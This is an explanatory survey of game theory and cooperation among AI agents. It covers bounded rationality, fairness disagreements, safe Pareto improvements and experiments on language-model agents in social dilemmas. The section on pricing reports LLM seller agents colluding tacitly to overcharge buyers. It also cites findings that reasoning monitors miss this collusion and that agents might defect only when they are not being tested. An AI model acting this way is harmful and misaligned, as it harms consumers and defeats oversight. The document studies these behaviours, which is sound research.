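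Naudé describes a way for an agent to account for the computation needed to make a decision. The agent starts with a habitual strategy, and its computing budget limits how far it can move from that strategy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance and can be expressed in bits. A quantiliser already has such a limit. With $q = 0.1$, it moves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits from its base distribution.

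*Prismal view of ethics* (Isufi, Poje and colleagues, 2022) describes norms as conventions that can turn common, complicated dilemmas between people into simpler coordination problems. But Stenseke rejects the idea that following rules is always computationally easier than weighing consequences. Somebody has to find the rules, interpret them and check that they are still good. A convention may last only because nobody gains by abandoning it alone, even if another would be better for everyone.

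An agent can also learn a rule from examples. If one rule in a set of $H$ candidates is correct, a standard result gives the number of examples that is enough to learn it:

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{H}{\delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable rate of mistakes and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 candidate rules, about 230 examples are enough for the agent to be 99 per cent sure of making mistakes in at most 5 per cent of similar cases. If the agent considers every possible rule based on 30 yes-or-no facts, the formula gives about 15 billion examples. To reduce that number, the designer has to decide in advance which facts or kinds of rule are morally relevant.

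In some games, limited reasoning even helps agents to cooperate. Perfect maximisers defect throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, because they reason backwards from the end. Stenseke cites a proof by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds. Roy Radner showed that players who accept a payoff close to the best can also cooperate for longer. Suppose a player scores 3 in a round for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, as in the soldiers' game. Over 100 rounds with a cooperator, a player who always cooperates scores 300, and one who defects only in the last round scores 99 × 3 + 4 = 301. A player who ignores gains of less than 1 per cent has no reason to defect in that round, so the backward reasoning does not start.

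## When agents follow different rules: exploitation, disagreement and collusion

A designer who chooses a rule for her agent can't choose which other agents it will meet. Some will exploit it, as selfish learners exploited cooperative ones in Tennant's mixed pairings. Others may be built with equally good intentions but follow a different idea of fairness. Agents that cooperate perfectly with each other may harm people outside the game by doing so.

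### Which types spread and which die out

If owners copy the agents that earn the most, successful types become more common. The replicator equation is a simple model of this process:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, $f_i$ is its average payoff and $\bar f$ is the average payoff of the whole population. A type's share grows when its average payoff is higher than the population's.

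Suppose agents meet at random to play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. A share $u$ of them are unconditional cooperators, $d$ are defectors, and $k$ are conditional cooperators that always recognise whom they are dealing with. Their average payoffs are

$$f_u = 3-2d, \qquad f_d = 2+2u, \qquad f_k = 3-d$$

Conditional cooperators earn more than unconditional ones whenever there are any defectors. Since the three shares add up to 1, $f_d - f_k = u - k$, so defectors earn more than conditional cooperators only while unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. In the population used to compare Danielson's robots (60 per cent unconditional cooperators, 10 per cent defectors and 30 per cent conditional cooperators), the defectors first grow to about 26 per cent. By then, far fewer unconditional cooperators are left to exploit, and the defectors die out, leaving about 80 per cent conditional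 and 20 per cent unconditional cooperators.

The result changes if a conditional cooperator loses, say, 0.1 points per game by checking its partner's type. It then scores less than an unconditional cooperator whenever defectors make up less than 10 per cent of the population. Once defectors become rare, unconditional cooperators replace the conditional ones, and defectors spread again by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. From almost any starting mixture, these swings widen until only defectors are left. A lone conditional cooperator can't then spread, because it gets 1.9 and the defectors get 2.

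In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) also found that the effort of judging others matters. They simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which a language model, mainly GPT-5-mini, controlled each agent. Every run started with four types of agent, two of each. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their moral concern, kin-focused agents about their relatives, and selfish agents about themselves. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob and fight, and children inherited their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive a run.

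| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from the universal agents' help and spent their surplus on their own children. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents and refused to work with them. Nobody made this mistake about universal agents, because they helped everyone.

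Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal agents do best when judging others takes a lot of effort. The runs with hidden types fit this conclusion, but those with less time to talk do not, because reciprocal agents survived in three of them and universal agents in two. There were only four runs per setting, so a difference of one run means little. The selfish agents were also easy to detect because they robbed and fought, and some attacked each other when food was scarce. A defector that concealed its intentions could have harmed the universal agents more, as it does in the replicator model.

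### Two ideas of fairness

Suppose two companies' delivery agents share a depot. If both use schedule A, the first company gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both use schedule B, each gets 2. If they choose different schedules, their deliveries clash and both get nothing. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with these payoffs to show how well-meaning agents can fail to cooperate.

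| Standard of fairness | Choice | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | A | 4, 1 |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off player | B | 2, 2 |
| Highest product of gains (Nash) | Toss a coin | 3, 1.5 |

If one designer builds her agent to seek the highest total and the other builds his to help the worse-off player, the first agent chooses A, the second chooses B, and both get 0. This is the worst result by all three standards. The problem would be milder if the schedules gave the players 3, 2 and 2, 3, because every impartial standard would then allow a coin toss.

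Stastny and colleagues tested this with two kinds of learning agent. One took into account how its partner was learning. The other learned to cooperate according to a given welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's payoffs into one score, and to punish partners that defected. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately still cooperated when they met. In the schedule game and an unequal version of the Coin Game, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. In the unequal Coin Game, the punishing agents also mistook some of their partners' attempts at fairness for defection and punished them.

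The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent finds that its partner is following another function in its set, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

An agent flexible enough to accept either standard is at a disadvantage, because it gives in to an agent that accepts only its own. The owners in the schedule game therefore face another game when they decide how flexible to make their agents.

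| | Second insists on B | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First insists on A** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each owner does best by insisting if the other gives way, but if both insist, both get nothing. This is a game of Chicken, so more flexible agents don't remove the conflict between their owners.

### Improving a game without predicting it

The owners of two agents could avoid a clash by agreeing on an outcome in advance. But each may expect the other to give way, and neither will accept an agreement that seems worse than what they expect without one. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that both owners can accept whatever they expect. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that guarantees every owner at least as much as they would have got if the agents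 had played the original game.

In their main example, two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert. If both send an army, they fight a devastating war. The governments can instead tell the commissions to send no armies, but to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions' choice then has the same structure, so they should make the same demands, but if both claim the desert, the result is a harmless dispute. Without the second instruction, both commissions might make bolder demands, and one country could lose territory it would otherwise have gained.

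*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a numerical example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players can each dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. The players agree to let their agents nominally choose "dare" or "swerve", and then to carry out actions and payments that produce the results in the last column.

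| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first agent dares, for example, the second player concedes and the first player gives the second 3 of the resulting 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both agents dare, the players draw lots. They have a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise they receive the payoffs from both swerving.

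Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. This halves the differences between each player's payoffs, so the temptations and risks keep the same proportions. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each dares one time in six in both the old and new games, but the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8. Neither player is worse off in any row, so the players don't need to know whether their agents would play this equilibrium.

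The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The agents must never choose an action when another would be better whatever the others do, and they must play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Language models may not meet the second condition, since relabelling the actions changed the choices of Tennant's trained models. The agents must also have no conflicting goals of their own. The instructions must be binding and take effect only if the other owner gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

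Owners may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. In the Chicken example, they could instead add 2 to the first player's payoff in every row and leave the second player's unchanged, or do the reverse. Both changes are safe, but the players prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several methods in randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but harder to agree on. In the game about insisting on a schedule, their results imply that a safe improvement with payments exists but can benefit only the first company. The owners still risk less than before, because they play the original game if they fail to agree.

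*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes a different approach, in which programs "renegotiate". They first compute what they would have done by default. If the outcome would be inefficient, they switch to an outcome that is at least as good for everyone.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Sellers in a market face a social dilemma too. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied a simulated market with four sellers, whose products cost 1 to make. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium, and the monopoly price gives the sellers the highest total profit. Buyers' surplus measures how much buyers gain from being able to buy.

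| | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 | +0.72 |
| Total profit of the four sellers | 0.33 | 0.80 | +0.48 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 | −0.66 |
| Everyone together | 1.35 | 1.16 | −0.18 |

If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and reduces each rival's profit to 0.08, so undercutting is defection. High prices are successful cooperation among the sellers, but buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

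Several of the designs in earlier sections would make collusion worse if they counted only the sellers as players. An agent that maximises the sellers' total payoff chooses the monopoly price, and so does a fully Kantian one. A utilitarian agent that also counted the buyers would charge only the cost of production. The designer therefore has to decide whose interests count before choosing a rule for cooperation.

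Language models can arrive at high prices without being told to cooperate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of agents to maximise long-run profit and let them see past prices but not communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the prompt repeated the aim of long-run profit than when it mentioned that lower prices sell more. When the researchers rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. They found similar results with the more recent GPT-5.2.

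Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies and ran each mixture 20 times. The second column shows how much the sellers earned of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing.

| Sellers | Share of extra profit | Average price | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0.29 |
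| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 0.35 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 0.98 |

The GPT sellers did not compete, and their prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both buyers and sellers. Mixing the models protected buyers only some of the time. The market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the uniform markets, but on average mixed markets were not significantly less collusive.

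The agent that raised prices also tended to gain less from the increase. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of this small difference, DeepSeek earned 87 per cent of the possible extra profit per seller and Gemini earned 59 per cent. All four sellers overcharged the buyers, but DeepSeek also exploited Gemini. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five.

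Moral training may reduce this kind of harm without preventing it. When the prompt hinted at collusion, the moral agents trained by Lu and colleagues set relatively low prices, but these were still above the competitive level. This evidence comes from only three runs.

Competition law has long prohibited agreements to fix prices, and using software to carry them out is no defence. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a British case from 2016 in which two poster sellers on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their pricing software accordingly. The law is harder to apply when agents arrive at high prices independently, because it has usually required some agreement or coordinated practice between competitors.

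Authorities are nevertheless warning companies that they remain responsible. According to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the UK's competition authority says the ban on cartels covers algorithms that businesses operate. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Lee points out that blame is also hard to assign because the company whose agent leads prices upwards may profit least.

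### Showing which rule an agent follows

An agent that could prove which rule it follows could cooperate more easily with strangers, and its owner could show a regulator that it does not collude. A short program can prove its rule by revealing its code, as the code-reading agents did. This doesn't work for a language model, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned parameters that even its developers largely cannot interpret.

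A model's written reasoning is easier to read but can mislead. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the reasoning and behaviour of nine models in pricing games. The most collusive model's stated intentions to cooperate were accurate, but the structure of its reasoning did not match how it made decisions. The model whose reasoning had the most faithful structure also kept prices above the competitive level. They conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

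Verifying an agent's model and prompt would not be enough to establish whether it will keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the way sellers deploy a model can determine whether prices rise. Agents that set one price each period after seeing the full history, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high when competing with copies of themselves. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents instead used summaries of past results to choose, periodically, a range of prices and the probability of each. An inspector would therefore also have to check the agent's memory, the information it receives and the form of its answers.

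Tests can show what an agent does without explaining why. If an agent defects at random in 1 per cent of situations, 300 independent tests have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. But if it defects only when the stakes are higher than in any test, or when it can tell that nobody is testing it, more tests of the same kind won't help.

Checking what an agent has done is often more practical than proving what rule it follows. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards. A deposit can make such a commitment credible. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gains 1, so if there is an even chance of detection, an agent that would forfeit a deposit of more than 2 has reason to cooperate. Its partner doesn't need to know whether it is moral or selfish. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest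 that smart contracts, which are publicly verifiable programs on a blockchain, could specify what agents must do. The contracts can enforce payments automatically, but someone has to supply reliable information about anything that happens off the blockchain.

Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), an external enforcement system reduced collusion between language-model sellers, but prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not.

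Sellers could run a legal risk by proving their rules to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice not to publish information about pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret doing so as communication with competitors. A pricing agent may therefore need to reveal its rule to a regulator while keeping it secret from its rivals.

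## What language-model agents do in social dilemmas

Developers seldom give a language-model agent an explicit decision rule such as maximin or tit-for-tat. How it acts depends on its general training and its prompt, so researchers have to test it in social dilemmas to find out what it does. Their experiments since 2025 show large differences between models, and often between tests of the same model.

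### Moral choices that cost something

MoralSim, a test from May 2025 described in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, adds a moral story to a familiar game. In one story, the agent runs a company with one rival. Each month, both companies choose whether to train their product on data that violates users' privacy. Suppose there are 100 new users. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the total to 60 and each gets 30. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because violating privacy brings a company more users whatever its rival does.

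In the other stories, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, and two manufacturers choose between a cheap, polluting cleaner and a safe one. Each story also has a public goods version, and each game has a neutral version without a story. Nine models played against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected, with and without a threat of elimination for earning too little. The researchers ran each of the resulting 32 set-ups five times. They gave the agents no explicit goal.

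| Model | Cooperation, neutral game | Cooperation, moral story | Matched partner's last move, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
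| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

The stories made every model more cooperative, but none made the moral choice consistently. Half of the partners always defected, so a conditional cooperator would score only a little over 50 per cent, and a score near that level is not necessarily a sign of weak morals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to this pattern. To reach 76 per cent, GPT-4o-mini must have cooperated with defectors about half the time or more. Whether this is a virtue depends on who would suffer from retaliation. Breaking a contract because the partner did harms the partner who broke it first, while answering one privacy violation with another harms users who did nothing wrong.

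Every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. One likely reason is that only the public goods game allows partial contributions. GPT-4o's score dropped sharply when the researchers counted only full contributions. The threat of elimination lowered every model's score. Most models behaved best in the contract story, where the victim is a business partner, and worst in the privacy story, where the victims are outsiders. The researchers suggest that this is because the players are partners in the contract story and rivals in the other two. The partner's conduct best predicted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices. Llama 3.3 70B was the hardest to predict, as all the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation in its scores.

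### Newer models and the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played auctions and coordination games with similar skill but differed greatly in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 10 |
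|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated one.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both reward cooperation and punish defection, but they behave differently in round 10, when nobody can punish a defection any more. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely, as a self-interested agent would if it had cooperated only for its reputation. Claude still cooperated more than half the time, as a constrained maximiser would with a cooperative partner. Affonso suggests that Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that the explanation may instead be that they don't reason backwards from the end of the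 game.

The overall rates are not strictly comparable. Affonso tested the nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, only against fixed strategies and only once in each combination. The 16 cheaper models also played one another. A conditional cooperator's rate depends on its opponents, so it might look less moral against opponents that defect more often. But GPT-5 Nano defected against cooperators almost every time, so its opponents can't explain its low rate.

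Cooperation rates also varied widely between versions of a model. They fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, they rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 in Gemini 3 Flash. These results are therefore not a safe guide to how a model's successors will behave, and a company that upgrades its negotiating agent may get one that behaves quite differently.

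Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not predict how hard a model bargains either. When models bargained with one another over a sum, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of it on average, regardless of how often they cooperated. Affonso also cites a study of shopping agents in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45 per cent of its purchases, while GPT-5.1 chose it in 6 per cent. Like the pricing agents, these agents can move money from one firm to another depending on which model the user chooses.

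### Does more reasoning make models more selfish?

Some of the evidence from 2025 suggests that models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. The two least cooperative models in MoralSim, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, both reason this way. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which answered without lengthy reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models contributed less to public goods.

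*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models fail to help each other even when they would lose nothing by helping. Across 45 runs, the researchers collected 8,807 private notes that the agents wrote while playing. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its notes, although the task had no market. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever withheld help deliberately but still did badly because it was not competent enough at the task, so a poor joint result does not prove that the agents were selfish.

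More recent results suggest instead that reasoning makes a model respond more strongly to its partner and the payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Non-reasoning models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. In a harmony game, where cooperating is best for the player as well as the partner, the reasoning models cooperated every time, with one run per condition, while the non-reasoning models did not fully understand the game. On this evidence, reasoning makes a model look selfish against a partner that never reacts, as in MoralSim, and cooperative with a generous one.

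### Groups of agents

Retaliation is harder in a large group because an agent can't punish one free rider without hurting everyone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words and then turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 strategies played 20-round games in groups of up to 256.

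There were three games. In the public goods game, contributions double before the group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit of 2 if at least half of the players each give up 1. In the common pool game, each player has an equal share of a resource and takes either half or all of that share. The resource grows back completely if everyone takes half of their share, but it is gone for good if everyone takes all of it.

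Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. They ran each simulation 100 times, with 2,000 rounds of copying in each run. In the table, 0 per cent is the lowest possible total payoff in a game and 100 per cent is the highest.

| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
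|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Much of this decline comes from the games. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so free-riding is far more tempting in the larger group. Small groups also vary more by chance. A group made up entirely of collective agents does very well, and other users then copy its members.

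The same instruction also produced different behaviour in different models. In four-player public goods games, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time and Gemini's 39 per cent. Gemini's selfish strategies, however, cooperated enough to keep total payoffs fairly high even when every member of a group was selfish, while GPT's produced almost the worst possible result. Collective strategies did not always produce good results. In groups of 64 sharing a common pool, Gemini's achieved only half of the possible payoff, and in the collective risk game, groups made up mostly of collective agents contributed more than necessary. Because the prompts specified an attitude, the experiment shows how models carry out their users' wishes, not what they would do unprompted.

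Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, gave agents no fixed attitude. They placed 225 agents at random in nine neighbourhoods of 50 places each and let them move. An agent's payoff depends on $\rho$, the share of places occupied in its neighbourhood. The payoff is $2\rho$ when $\rho$ is at most one half and $1.5-\rho$ when it is higher, so payoffs are highest when each neighbourhood has 25 agents.

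Suppose one neighbourhood has 20 agents, who get 0.8 each, and another has 30, who get 0.9 each. An agent that moves from the first to the second gets 0.88, a gain of 0.08. But the 19 agents it leaves drop to 0.76 each, and the 30 it joins drop to 0.88 each, so the total falls by 1.28. Selfish moves can leave some neighbourhoods too full and others too empty.

Agents running on o1-mini and o3-mini ended with about 86 per cent of the best possible total. Those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100 per cent, often through moves that helped the group but not the agent that moved. Li and colleagues conclude that some models are egoists and others altruists. Given a public message board, o1-mini's agents endorsed messages urging everyone to keep the neighbourhoods balanced. The board raised their result to 93 per cent but made almost no difference to o3-mini's.

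The labels "egoist" and "altruist" may not apply beyond this experiment. DeepSeek-R1 was labelled an altruist here but made the moral choice only 15.3 per cent of the time in MoralSim. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues prompted agents to consider the group's payoff as well as their own. Li and colleagues don't give the number of repeat runs, and some of their percentages may describe very few decisions. For example, they report that 53.8 per cent of Gemini's moves were altruistic and 38.5 per cent benefited everyone, which would fit 7 and 5 moves out of 13.

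### Do good examples change motives?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested whether agents cooperate more when they play alongside "anchors", simple programs that always contribute everything. They used a ten-player public goods game in which contributions triple. Each of the 108 sessions had zero, one or two anchors, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 controlled the other players. They also varied whether players could see one another's contributions and whether players knew the game would end after ten rounds, and ran each combination three times.

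Without anchors, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round in the baseline condition. With one anchor they stayed almost level, and with two they rose by about 1 point a round. Making individual contributions public had about as much effect as one anchor.

To find out why, Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution and split its own contribution into three parts:

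$$\text{own contribution} = \text{others' average} + \text{error in prediction} + \text{departure from prediction}$$

For example, if the others give 60 per cent on average and an agent expects them to give 50 but gives 45 itself, the parts are 60, −10 and −5. With two anchors, agents underestimated the others' contributions by 5 points more than they did without anchors, and gave 4 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchors improved the agents' surroundings while the agents became more willing to free-ride.

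The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the "others" include the anchors. If every ordinary agent always gives 50 per cent, adding two anchors raises the average of an agent's nine companions from 50 to 61 per cent. An agent that predicts this correctly and still gives 50 sees its departure from its prediction drop from 0 to −11 points, even though its behaviour has not changed.

In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Previous experience with anchors had no significant overall effect. Gemini still gave generously, DeepSeek gave about 4 tokens out of 10 and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The exception was that GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more than otherwise expected after games with two anchors and public contributions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a lasting pretence rather than a moral change.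 But the test can't determine motives, because a sincere conditional cooperator would also give less to strangers it had no reason to trust.

### The same game with other numbers and languages

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser should do. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether this scaling changes what language models do. Five models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the payoffs multiplied by between 0.01 and 1,000. They played 10,000 games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

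| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the payoffs grew. Because the models reacted differently, averaging their results hides much of the effect. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others. The guarantee behind the safe Pareto improvements discussed earlier depends on agents playing a game the same way after such a change of scale, so owners could not rely on it with these models.

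The prompt included a line that read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Strangely, all five models cooperated more at the two smallest scales when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the models may have mistaken penalties for rewards. In this game, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both choose option B and 6 if both choose A. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option A is therefore defection. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the roles of A and B reversed. Option B would always bring it 2 or 4 more than A, but both players would do better if both chose A than if both chose B. A selfish model would then choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative model would choose A.

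Some evidence supports this explanation. The Arabic and Chinese prompts mistakenly told agents to maximise a reward. In an earlier version of the experiment, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when the numbers were small and the prompt was in Vietnamese. They also ran a three-player public goods game with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and contributions generally collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English.

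The amount of history an agent is given can matter as well. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, answering without written reasoning, cooperated 99 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when given one past round and 25 per cent when given 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time, however much history it was given. But the same model cooperated only 20 per cent of the time in MoralSim's neutral games. In Affonso's experiments, it cooperated 14 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after a partner had defected. Calling such a model cooperative or selfish therefore makes little sense without naming the test.

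*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) examines all 276 pairings of 23 models in four games and finds more cooperation between models that represent information in similar ways. Self-play experiments like Han's may therefore overestimate how much a model would cooperate with a different model.

Some changes of wording have little effect. In MoralSim, paraphrasing the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 while keeping the same language and numbers changed cooperation by less than 2 percentage points on average.

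### Human averages without human individuals

Some researchers hope to use language models as substitutes for people in experiments. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a large network. They then studied Llama 4 in more detail because its average cooperation was closest to that of the people. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

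In a network where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. In a more irregular network, the spread was similar, at 15 points for the agents and 16 for people. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones but did not correct this.

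Conditional cooperation depends on how cooperation is distributed within a group, as well as on the average rate. A group in which everyone cooperates in 37 per cent of rounds has the same average as a group in which 37 per cent of members always cooperate and the rest never do. A conditional cooperator can find reliable partners only in the second group, so a simulation with the right average may still wrongly predict whether such an agent would succeed.

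### What people expect of a model that acts for them

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge decisions by a person or by a language model acting for a person. In the first experiment, the decision-maker divided £10 with someone who had no say. Participants rated each of the 11 possible divisions from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so the ratings measure what people believe the shared norm to be.

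Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both people and models. But they rated 8 of the 11 divisions, including the equal split, less appropriate when a model made them. The largest difference, about 0.2 points, was for giving away £4. Users therefore can't expect others to excuse a selfish division because a model chose it.

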